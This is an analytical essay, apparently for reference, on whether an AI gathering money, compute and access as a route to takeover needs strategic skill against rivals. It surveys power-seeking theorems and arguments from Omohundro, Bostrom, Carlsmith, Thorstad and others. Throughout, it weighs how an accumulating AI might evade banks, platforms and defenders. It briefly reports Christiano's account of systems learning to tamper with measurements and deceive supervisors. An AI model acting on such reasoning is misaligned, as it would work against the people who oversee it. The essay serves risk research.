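# Does gaining contested resources require adversarial strategic skill?

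## The claim that accumulation needs less foresight, and the objection

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot afterwards reverse. In the best-known scenarios, the system follows a takeover plan, a worked-out sequence of actions that ends in such control. In a different account, the system gathers money, computing power ("compute") and access to other people's machines and accounts because these would serve many later plans, and it postpones the choice among those plans. This strategy can be called "option-preserving accumulation". It matters for estimates of risk because it seems to require less foresight. A system too short-sighted to plan a takeover might still reach a position from which a takeover is easy.

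The objection is that other people own these resources or want them too. Sellers, rivals, banks and security teams respond to what the system does, and doing well against them may require the same modelling of opponents that accumulating resources was supposed to avoid.

### Why resources seem useful for almost any goal

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that an agent with more of them can do more towards almost any goal. His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess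 games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he pointed out that even this robot needs computation to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, even by burglary if necessary.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called it the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain intermediate aims would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. A note to the paper considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources without limit, to check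 and recheck its count, "if there were no relevant cost". That condition fails for any resource that someone else is prepared to defend.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals, along with resources and information. An agent that does not yet know which plan it will want can keep its options open by gathering resources that most plans would use, then choose a plan when it knows more.

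This claim is an inference from the convergence thesis, not part of it. The scenario in Bostrom's 2014 book runs counter to it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, says that the system improves itself, makes a robust long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and only then acts openly.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for accumulation goes like this:

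1. Money, compute and access raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and later plans.
2. An agent therefore has a reason to gather them before it has settled on any plan.
3. Recognising that reason takes only a short planning horizon (the distance ahead that an agent must foresee consequences in order to choose well now). The agent must foresee that resources will be useful, but not how it will use them.
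4. Actually gathering the resources also takes little strategic skill.
5. With enough resources in hand, an agent can take control by a shorter or cruder plan than it would have needed at the start.
6. So an agent that could not have planned a takeover at the outset may still come within reach of one.

The objection denies premise 4, but other premises are disputed too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gave an imaginary agent randomly selected desires and found a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources. That would weaken premise 1 but not the claim that keeping options open is valuable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, supported premise 1 with theorems about a single agent that has no rivals. Premise 5 depends on how much long-term planning a takeover would require, which is also disputed.

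People who accept premise 3 tend to assume premise 4 without noticing, because wanting a resource is easy to confuse with getting it. Bostrom's thesis is that agents will pursue resources, which leaves open whether they will obtain them. In tracing the route from power-seeking to catastrophe, Tarsney adds the assumption that the agents are likely to succeed and ties it to superhuman capability. An argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, also separates the convergence thesis from the premise that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on earth under its control.

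A set of "superpowers", including economic productivity, supports that separate premise. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also attaches a condition to its conclusion about what such a system would do: "at least in the absence of intellectual peers".

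So the classic texts support premise 4 only for a system that nobody can compete with. The accumulation account applies the premise to a much weaker system, which cannot yet plan a takeover and whose rivals may be equally or more capable. Other evidence is needed to support the premise in that case.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that drivers have many destinations but almost all of them must stop for fuel. This popular illustration fits premise 1 well, but it hides the gap because the fuel isn't contested. A filling station posts its price, sells to nearly anyone and has no stake in where the driver is going.

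### Who contests money, compute and access

A resource is contested when another party has both the ability and a reason to block its acquisition, bid up its price, exploit the buyer or reverse the gain. An agent that earns money in a market faces rivals who undercut it and counterparties (the other side of a transaction, such as a supplier, customer, lender or platform) who may overcharge, deliver bad goods or fail to pay. Regulators can forbid the business, and a platform can close the account. For compute, other buyers bid for the same machines, and the seller chooses its customers. Owners of computer systems usually don't want to sell access to them, and defenders look for intruders and revoke any unauthorized access they find. The contest over access therefore continues after the agent gains it, and the harder part may be retention, which means keeping a resource after others have noticed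 that the agent has it.

Omohundro's own account of resource acquisition includes many such contests. He reasoned that a system will try to acquire resources quickly, partly for the "first mover advantage in preventing others from using them". Where others already hold the resources, he lists methods ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to murder, all of which involve someone who may fight back. He also argued that systems have reason to detect deception and resist manipulation, and he looked to law and its enforcement to restrain them. More generally, whatever is useful for almost any goal is useful to almost everybody, so the better premise 1 holds, the more competition an accumulator should expect, which works against the accumulation account.

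Suppose an agent needs 10,000 hours of processor time for a job that will bring in $3 for each hour, and a seller lists the time at $2 an hour. If nothing else happens, the agent buys the time, finishes the job and gains $10,000. But the seller can refuse, perhaps because the agent fails an identity check. The seller can also raise the price. If the agent reveals a deadline in its messages, the seller may ask $2.90, which cuts the gain to $1,000. Or the seller can cancel. If the job pays only on completion and the seller withdraws the machines after 8,000 hours, the agent has spent $16,000 and earned nothing.

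None of these setbacks requires a long planning horizon, since the whole contest may last a week. Foresight and skill against opponents are separate demands, and a task can require much of one and little of the other. A sealed-bid auction takes only one move, but the result depends on what the other bidders do. Planting an oak wood requires planning a century ahead without having to predict what anyone else will do. Accumulation plausibly requires less foresight, but the objection is about skill against opponents, so showing that an accumulator can be short-sighted does not answer it.

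### The parts of strategic skill

Adversarial strategic skill is the ability to choose well when the result depends on others who respond to the choice. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, and there is little need to separate these skills in a superintelligence, which has all of them in abundance. *Why We Need Friendly AI* lists harvesting resources and strategic action as separate abilities, though for a system that excels at both. A weaker agent may have one ability without the other, and the purchase of computing time shows what each contributes.

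An opponent model is a representation of what a particular other party knows, wants and will do. Suppose it costs the seller $1.40 an hour to run machines that would otherwise stand idle. A buyer who works this out can offer $1.50 and, if the seller accepts, end up with $15,000 instead of $10,000. Looking ahead means working out how others will respond before acting, for instance seeing that an unusually large first order will prompt a review of the account. Deception might mean hiding the deadline, and detecting deception might mean judging whether the seller's "other interested customer" exists.

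Commitment is the least obvious part. Bostrom noted that an agent can lose beneficial deals because partners do not trust it to keep its side. He suggested that it might therefore adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, argued that an agent that openly comes to value retribution, even at its own expense, makes its threats credible and so deters attack.

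Execution consists of speed, accuracy, persistence and low cost, and an agent can achieve a lot with it without any of the skills above. An agent that saves its work every hour loses at most an hour's computation when the seller cancels, if it can resume elsewhere. An agent whose software finishes the job in half the machine time has a cost advantage, meaning that it can produce the same competitive effort more cheaply than a rival, and it can outbid the others without knowing anything about them. A fixed rule, which is a policy set in advance that uses no model of the particular rivals it meets, can also partly substitute for those skills. For example, the rule "Ask three sellers and never pay more than $2.50" stops the seller from charging the agent $2.90. If the next seller asks $2.20, the agent still gains $8,000.

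How well such substitutes work depends partly on the opposition. In his lecture, Omohundro described an agent with circular preferences, which would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will travel in circles, and adversaries can find such inconsistencies and take its money. A naive accumulator is vulnerable to this, but it can protect itself by making its preferences consistent, which doesn't require modelling anyone. Omohundro added that economic competition puts pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An agent may therefore survive with glaring faults until someone is able and motivated to exploit them, and it can need more skill as it becomes a more rewarding target.

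### A strong objection and a weak one

The strong form of the objection is that gathering contested resources takes the same kind of adversarial skill as planning a takeover, and just as much of it. If so, accumulating resources first would not let an agent take over with less skill. An agent unable to plan a takeover directly would be outbid, cheated or shut out long before it had gathered enough to matter.

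In its weak form, the objection is only that accumulation takes some of that skill. If so, Premise 4 is false, but a revised premise might still be true, namely that accumulation takes some skill but less than a takeover plan does. For example, an agent might need to be able to judge a supplier's honesty but not to foresee how governments would react to an attempt at control. The weak objection moves the threshold at which accumulation becomes dangerous but doesn't establish how far.

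The strong and weak objections call for different evidence. A few agents with poor strategic skill that won and kept large contested holdings would be enough to refute the strong objection. The weak one would survive, because those agents may still have needed a little skill, or a better strategist might have taken the resources from them. For both objections, success at a small scale is poor evidence about success at a large one. Buying one batch of computing time meets little opposition, whereas cornering a large part of the supply would draw in competitors and governments.

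### What would count as evidence

One test is whether fixed rules succeed against rivals who respond. If a buyer that follows the $2.50 rule does about as well as buyers who study each seller, then that contest does not require modeling opponents during play. But a rule may reflect its writer's strategic insight. Someone chose $2.50 because they understood how sellers behave, and the rule may fail when sellers adapt.

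A more direct test adds an opponent model to an agent and changes nothing else. The difference in gains measures how much the model helps in that contest, but does not by itself show that the agent needs it. In the example, knowing the seller's costs raises the buyer's gain from $10,000 to $15,000, but a buyer without the model still gets its computing time and makes a profit. The test shows that the model is required only if the agent without it loses money or fails to get the resource.

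The remaining test compares the same agents alone and in competition. If the agents that run a business well without rivals also do well once rivals enter, execution probably explains most of their success. If the ranking changes, strategic skill is the obvious explanation, but thinner margins can also change the ranking by making small execution errors matter more, and so can a few lucky runs. Researchers need records of what the agents did to distinguish these explanations, for example to check whether a failing buyer misread the seller or forgot to save its work.

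## Arguments about whether contested gains are still easier than a takeover

Proponents of the accumulation account can grant that sellers, rivals and defenders respond, and still claim that outmaneuvering them takes less skill than planning a takeover. Most of their reasons concern whether the task can be split into smaller steps. An accumulator can make a thousand small purchases, whereas a takeover largely succeeds or fails as a whole.

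### Small gains and quick feedback

An agent can acquire money and compute in small amounts. It can buy ten hours of processor time, see whether the machines work, and change its offer the next day, whereas a takeover plan produces its main result only at the end.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that if a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded only after a long series of actions, each of which may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the series. If the risk of a dead end is 5% per step, the system completes a 10-step task about 60% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that in the real world. An AI that accumulates resources partly avoids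 the problem because it can make a similar purchase another day, whereas it could not practise a takeover on the same governments.

But this feedback comes from people who may want to mislead the agent. A dishonest supplier can deliver three small orders on time to win a large one. An agent that earns 20% on three orders of $1,000 and then loses a $10,000 order is down $9,400. A cap on order size would limit the damage without any model of the supplier, but it would also slow the agent's growth. Rivals change their behaviour too, so what the agent learned last month may no longer hold. The agent finds out quickly whether it has obtained something, but it may wait a year for the audit or security review that decides whether it can keep it. It can therefore learn a lot about buying and selling from feedback, but little about what provokes a rare but severe response.

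### Surviving a loss

An accumulator can also survive frequent losses. If a rival outbids it at an auction, it keeps its money. An agent that wins 55 of 100 equal bets comes out ahead, but a takeover attempt with a 55% chance of success has a 45% chance of ending in failure and probably shutdown.

This argument works only if one failure doesn't endanger the agent's other gains. If each acquisition carries a 1% risk of exposing the agent in a way that leads to its shutdown, the risk of at least one such exposure over 100 independent acquisitions is about 63%. A platform may also close all of an agent's accounts after a single violation. The argument is much stronger for trade than for theft, because losing a lawful bid reveals little, while a failed break-in can reveal the intruder. Even a trader must judge which losses it can afford, though a rule such as "never stake more than 5% of the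 total" may replace much of that judgement.

### Meeting opponents one at a time

An agent needs a rough idea of one seller's costs to buy computing time well. An agent planning a takeover has to predict how governments, companies and armed forces would react to the attempt and to one another. Ten such parties form 45 pairs whose dealings could matter. An agent that trades with ten sellers separately can manage with a simple model of each, or with none if a fixed rule is good enough.

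An agent can also choose its opponents. A mediocre poker player can make money by playing against weaker players, and an agent could likewise avoid financial markets and sell translations of appliance manuals, where its competitors might be few and inattentive.

A large, unguarded profit attracts competitors, so easy niches are usually small or soon crowded. If a typical niche yields $30,000 a year, an agent needs more than 300 of them to earn $10 million in a year. A system that can run many copies of itself might manage this, and success would depend more on running each business cheaply and reliably than on strategic skill. But the copies would probably share payment processors and hosting companies, which could notice 300 similar businesses with one owner. Banks and security teams also exchange information about suspicious customers and intruders, so contests that began separately tend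 to become connected as the agent's total gains grow.

### Hiring or copying the missing skill

An agent that lacks strategic skill might get it by hiring a negotiator or consulting a stronger AI model. One of Barak and Edelman's arguments supports this, although they were writing about human managers. They imagine an "AI advisor" that explains how a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, will improve a measure the manager understands, such as market share. They contrast it with an "AI CEO" whose strategy has no short explanation and works only if the company follows it for years. They also note that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. An accumulator could therefore use advice it could not have produced, provided it can soon check the result, which would rarely be possible with advice on a takeover.

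The accumulator still has to choose its advisers and trust them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the essay online, compared people overseeing advanced AI systems to laypeople overseeing senior engineers at Amazon. He argued that where such oversight works, it is because people have built up trust in the experts over a long time. A layperson would have little chance of settling a dispute between two of them. An accumulator that hires advisers more skilled than itself would face the same difficulty. Its adviser would also learn what it owns and wants, and could inform on it or compete with it. Delegation thus replaces modelling many opponents with judging one adviser. That is probably easier, especially if the adviser has a track record or accepts payment by results, but it still takes some skill in detecting deception.

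Copying a successful rival's prices avoids the problem of trust, but the copied prices may stop working when the market changes, and anyone else can copy them too.

### Trade, and resources that users hand over

Many gains don't require anyone to lose. A seller with idle machines and a buyer with a profitable job can both benefit from a deal, so the buyer only has to negotiate the price. Users also give AI systems money, accounts and computing time because they want work done.

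People who give an AI system resources usually supervise how it uses them. A system with a $50,000 advertising budget can place advertisements, but its employer may read the records and can cancel the budget. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would ever trust an AI chief executive blindly.

Christiano thought that supervision might weaken. If AI systems become better than people at short tasks, people will need other AI systems to supervise them, and if alignment problems are widespread, the supervising systems may join in any misbehavior. He also described how training could teach concealment. If developers reward a system for measured results, it may learn to tamper with the measurements. When the developers discover this and train against it, the system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will catch later. He estimated a roughly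 40% chance that tampering would become a serious practical problem if developers kept using the techniques of the time.

A system that receives resources from users doesn't have to bargain for them, but it may have to deceive its supervisors to keep them, which takes adversarial skill. In Christiano's account, though, training produces the deception, and the system needs no more than human-level ability to plan ahead.

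### Keeping what the agent has gained

Keeping a contested resource may be harder than taking it. The owner doesn't know whom to guard against before a theft, but afterwards knows what is missing and can try repeatedly to get it back. If the owner tries once a month and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the thief has only a 28% chance of still having the resource after a year.

Opposition also grows as an actor gains more resources. A company with 1% of a market worries at most its closest rivals. At 40%, it is likely to draw the attention of competition authorities, and its large customers may start looking for a second supplier.

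However, an agent can also use its holdings to defend them. A rich agent can afford lawyers, backups and spare suppliers, and a large cost advantage could let it outlast rivals who are better strategists. Courts and police also do much of the work of protecting lawfully acquired property. An agent that attempted an open takeover would lose this protection when it most needed its holdings. Banks could freeze its money, and hosting companies could switch off its machines. This weakens the claim that an agent that gathers resources first can succeed with a cruder takeover plan.

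### Barak and Edelman on long-term planning

If elaborate long-term plans rarely work, an agent that cannot make them loses little. Barak and Edelman come close to saying this, although they are arguing against the fear that an AI system will outwit humanity by strategy. They accept for the sake of argument that AI systems able to carry out plans over years will exist, but deny that these would dominate, because the people opposing them will also have AI systems, built for short-term tasks such as writing software and finding security flaws.

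They mainly argue that superior reasoning brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon lengthens. Weather forecasters with powerful computers do far better than a simple rule when predicting a few days ahead, but their advantage disappears at longer ranges. The authors expect the same of companies and countries, which they call chaotic because small initial differences can grow large and many hard-to-predict people interact. Beyond some horizon, even a very capable agent would do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

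Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average at companies with 10 to 24 employees, 0.6 at companies with 25 to 249, and 0.85 at larger ones. Medical doctors scored 1.2 above average, but the heads of the largest companies earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about 3 standard deviations above average.

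Christiano found this the weakest part of the essay. Leaders also need experience and other abilities that correlate only modestly with test scores, and companies do not always choose the person who would perform best. Selecting for several qualities at once lowers the average on each, even if all of them matter. The scores also rise with the size of the company, as they would if ability helped people run larger companies. An army examination does not directly measure skill at bargaining or judging an opponent's intentions, so the data provide little evidence about adversarial strategic skill.

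Barak and Edelman's essay offers support both for and against the view that accumulating resources is easier than a takeover. They expect AI systems to be strongest at short-term goals, among which they count winning a chess game, a task that consists entirely of beating an opponent. They also place hacking and economic productivity among the skills of engineers and middle managers, not of leaders. But in a note they list setting up many companies to earn large sums as an example of the long-term planning that a takeover might require. Choosing investments for next week is short-term by their definition, while maximising a company's value over a decade is long-term. Accumulation could be a long series of short-term tasks, in which case their argument suggests that AI systems will be good at it. It also implies that rivals will use equally good systems, which would remove much of the accumulator's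 advantage.

### Replies about horizons and growth

Christiano agreed that short, well-defined decisions will probably suit AI systems best, but he disputed how separate long-term planning is, because he thought most of it was short-term reasoning about long-term questions. A person can spend an afternoon working out what a competitor will do next year, and a language model trained only to predict the next word still learns a lot about how events unfold over years. This is a problem for the accumulation account as well as for the essay, because if the abilities that win small contests also produce reasonable long-term plans, there may be few agents that can accumulate resources but cannot plan a takeover.

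Another participant in the online discussion came close to stating the accumulation account. In this version, the system doesn't settle on a plan because the future is hard to predict, and even below-human planning ability might be enough. One of the essay's authors asked why such a system would do better than people with similar ambitions and good short-term AI. He suggested that coordination and deterrence could stop it, as they stop people, as long as it was not much more capable than its opponents. The participant answered that people with such AI could plausibly take over in this way too. Neither examined how much skill it would take to gather the resources.

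Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to the argument from chaos. In a chaotic system whose states stay within limits, information about the starting point eventually disappears. Knowing that a day is five degrees warmer than usual barely helps predict the temperature two months later. Kosoy argued that resources and technology have no such limit on the relevant scale, since economic output has kept growing. If two companies worth $100 million and $50 million both grow by 7% a year, the first is still worth twice as much as the second after ten years. She concluded that AI systems could have a real advantage in long-term planning. Barak replied that a simple model best captures the predictable trend, and that the rest is noise in the long run.

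Each view gives some support to an accumulator. Kosoy's view implies that early gains can last, and Barak's implies that a simple rule such as "keep growing" captures most of what anyone can foresee. But total output is a poor model of a contested resource. A market share always lies between 0 and 100%, so Kosoy's point about unlimited growth does not apply to it, and one company can gain share only if others lose it. An economy can grow for a century while its leading companies change several times.

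### When success is uncertain

Whether an agent could gather contested resources is one question, and whether it would be worth the trouble is another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, took up the second for takeovers. He compared a system's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without a takeover. Leaving aside any reluctance to take the steps involved, his comparison comes down roughly to expected value. Let S be the value to the system of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of the benign alternative and p the probability of success. A takeover attempt is worthwhile only if

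p × S + (1 − p) × F > B,

which, when S is greater than F, means that p must exceed (B − F) / (S − F).

Carlsmith pointed out that the classic arguments assume a system that could take over very easily by many different paths. Its chance of success is then close to 1, and what it would lose by failing hardly matters. When success is less certain, the choice also depends on how much the system would lose and how good its alternatives are. In his variant of Bostrom's paperclip example, the system's goal is to have just one paperclip, and a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip makes a takeover much less attractive. If only a few paths are open, training that makes a system unwilling to lie or break into computers may block them.

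The same reasoning applies to smaller forms of power-seeking. Carlsmith noted that some systems might seek only somewhat more resources or freedom. Each contested acquisition has its own chance of success and its own consequences if it fails, so a rational agent will pass up many of them. Gallow used himself as an example in a passage quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's post. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

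Gathering resources can also raise the chance of success that a takeover attempt needs. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to a system (S), a failed one 0 (F) and not attempting one 60 (B). An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. Suppose gathering resources raises that chance from 20% to 70%. A richer system can also do more without a takeover, and if this raises B to 80, an attempt needs a better than 80% chance, so the system still has no reason to try even though it is closer to being able to take over.

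Matthew Barnett made a similar point in the discussion of Carlsmith's post. An AI system that wants paperclips could sell its labour and lawfully buy a vast number of them. To take over violently, it would have to pay for a war against people and other AI systems with strong reasons to resist, and it would risk being shut down if it failed. He added that the advantage of takeover over compromise can shrink even as takeover becomes easier.

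Another participant replied that a takeover need not be violent or illegal, since AI systems might spread an ideology that leads people to submit to them. Barnett conceded that his argument did not cover people peacefully handing over control. A further participant expected misaligned systems to choose plans that look harmless but shift the balance of power in their favour. Lawful accumulation could fit that description. Barnett's argument is good evidence that trade provokes less resistance than conquest, and so that some gains are easier than a takeover. It also gives a system that has accumulated resources successfully a reason not to attempt a takeover. But easier gains can still require skill, as when a lawful seller overcharges a naive buyer.

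### How much of the objection survives

An agent that trades in small units, meets opponents separately and can check the advice it pays for can do well while knowing far less about other people than a takeover planner must. The strong objection, that accumulation takes as much adversarial skill as planning a takeover, therefore fails for small holdings. Being able to survive losses also reduces how much the agent needs to know, as long as a failure does not expose it. Easy niches and resources from users are weaker grounds for rejecting the objection, because most easy niches are small and resources from users come with supervision.

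It is harder to say whether gaining large holdings is still easier than a takeover. Barak and Edelman's note treats fundraising as one part of planning a takeover, alongside political campaigns and secret laboratories. This would suggest that accumulation needs no more skill than the whole plan, provided the accumulator needs no more resources than the planner. It probably needs far more, because it relies on resources to make up for poor planning. To get them, it may have to deal with the same governments and coordinated rivals that a takeover plan has to overcome. These arguments don't show whether the strong objection holds at that scale.

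The weak objection holds at every scale. A spending cap works only if whoever set it understood the sellers, and an agent benefits from an adviser only if it can tell good advisers from bad ones.

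## Formal models of keeping options open, with and without rivals

Of the claims in the accumulation account, theorists have come closest to proving that keeping options open is valuable. Their "power-seeking theorems" show that, in certain simple worlds, most goals favour positions from which an agent can still reach many outcomes. The best-known theorems describe worlds where nobody is trying to close off those options.

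### What the theorems prove

These theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent making a series of choices. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy yields the most discounted reward on average.

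Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measured it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects from s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

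The main example is a junction with three one-way exits. One leads to permanent shutdown. Another leads to a left-hand room with two states, only one of which the agent can stay in. The third leads to a right-hand room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. The left-hand room has a power between these values.

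The result holds even if rewards are not random in this way. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes going right better. Each reward function that makes left better can therefore be matched with one that makes right better, so going left is better under at most half of the possible rearrangements. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the minimum share for which avoiding shutdown is better in a toy environment from half to three-quarters. They added that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once.

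A more powerful position is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### What the theorems assume

In a Markov decision process, taking the same action in the same state always has the same probability of leading to each result. The ghosts in Pac-Man fit this model even though they can kill the player, because they are part of the game's fixed rules. A seller who cancels one order in ten also fits, because the buyer faces a fixed 10% chance of cancellation. A seller who studies the buyer over many orders and changes the terms in response does not fit, because the same action by the buyer no longer has the same probability of leading to each result.

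The older theorems by Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar assumption about an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. Thorstad explained in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the proofs rely on "cheap lunches", ways of acting in a region that return at least the resources invested and sometimes more. An agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources if they are worth more elsewhere. A contested resource is often not a cheap lunch, because its owner can force the agent to use more resources on the attempt than it gains.

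The theorems of Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent already acts optimally. They noted that it would be odd to say a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. They described an agent that chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to two end states, both easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but the agent can reach two of them only by picking the one correct action out of an astronomically large number. If the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that knows only the easy routes has 1/2 on the right and still has 2/3 on the left, so it should go left. A market that rewards expert negotiation resembles the right branch, because it offers more options to an expert than to a beginner.

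Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a looser condition, that decision-makers be "retargetable". This roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function used in training, changes the outcome they steer towards. The condition brings the theory closer to real trained systems, but training can direct a system only towards outcomes it can reach. If rivals always outbid a system, rewarding it for winning will not make it win until it learns to bid better.

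The theorems therefore show what is worth having, and leave open how much skill an agent needs to get it.

### Thorstad's objections

Agents might not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He argued that to support fears of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking disempowers others.

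One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters the network, it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could neutralise a dangerous agent by offering it Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also undermines the argument that it would avoid shutdown.

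The objection also applies to an accumulator's holdings. A bank can freeze ten accounts with one decision, so they should not be counted as ten separate options. The important number is how many options would survive the same hostile act, and the theorems do not measure it.

Thorstad also doubted that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging rewards. Suppose a decent person can help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes, but that does not make the person likely to commit it. Training, like upbringing, makes some values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

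Thorstad's 2024 paper adds what he calls the "wise fool" problem. Writers on power-seeking often assume an agent is wise enough to overcome active human opposition from a weak starting position, yet model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Thorstad worried that such an agent would also be wise enough to see why it should not disempower people. The accumulation account has a related problem, because it describes a more limited agent and so cannot assume the same wisdom.

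### Tarsney's ranking of positions

Tarsney defended a more modest version of the claim, which makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. He modelled choices as a decision tree in which some branches depend on the agent and others on chance. In this model, a position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes.

Tarsney proved that if position A allows everything that position B allows, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. He suggested that extra money, energy or compute might extend an agent's possibilities in this way, though he admitted that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

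Contested resources rarely fit this description, because gaining them usually closes off other options. Whether the attempt is worthwhile then depends on the chance of failure, as in Carlsmith's comparison of takeover plans. That chance is a given number in Tarsney's tree, but in a contest it depends partly on how well the agent deals with its opponents.

Tarsney also proved that no ranking of positions by power can be complete and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and dislikes one prefers the first position, which guarantees a good result, to the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance.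 An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. "Gather resources and decide later" may therefore be incomplete advice, since the best resources to gather can depend on the goal.

His results predict most when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. They predict much less in a "complex multipolar world", where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agent cannot dominate. An accumulator starts in a multipolar world and hopes to gain nearly absolute power.

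Tarsney did not settle how far one agent's power comes at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, each has absolute power over the order. But power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

### A small example with a rival

Suppose an agent will end up with one of three outcomes, a, b or c, whose values are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Moving left leads to outcome a. Moving right keeps b and c open, so the agent can choose the better one later. Each outcome is equally likely to be the most valuable, so moving right is better with probability 2/3.

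Suppose that a rival closes either b or c after the agent has moved right. If the rival chooses at random, the remaining option is as likely to be better than a as worse, so moving right is better with probability 1/2. If the rival closes the better option, the agent gets the worse of b and c. That beats a only when a is the lowest of the three, which has probability 1/3. The table shows when moving right is better.

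| Rank of a among the three | No rival | Rival closes one at random | Rival closes the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Never | Never | Never |
| Middle | Always | Half the time | Never |
| Lowest | Always | Always | Always |
| Overall probability | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An option is useful only if rivals leave it open, so having more options helps when a rival can close only a few. With ten options on the right instead of two, moving right is better with probability 10/11 if there is no rival, and 9/11 if a rival closes the best of the ten. If the rival can close all but the worst, the probability falls to 1/11.

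The rival can close the better option on purpose only if it knows what the agent wants. An agent that hides its preferences can raise the 1/3 to 1/2. But secrecy helps little when the rival wants the same thing for itself, as often happens with money and compute, because the rival will then take the better option without considering the agent.

The example also shows what an opponent model can add. Suppose the agent knows all three values before it moves, and the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If it ignores rivals, it gets 0.75 on average when there are none, but only 0.50 when a hostile rival closes the better option. If it always assumes that the better option will disappear, it gets 0.67 without a rival and 0.58 against the hostile one. If it can use an opponent model to tell which situation it is in, it gets 0.75 and 0.58. The model therefore improves on the fixed assumption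 only when the rival turns out to be harmless.

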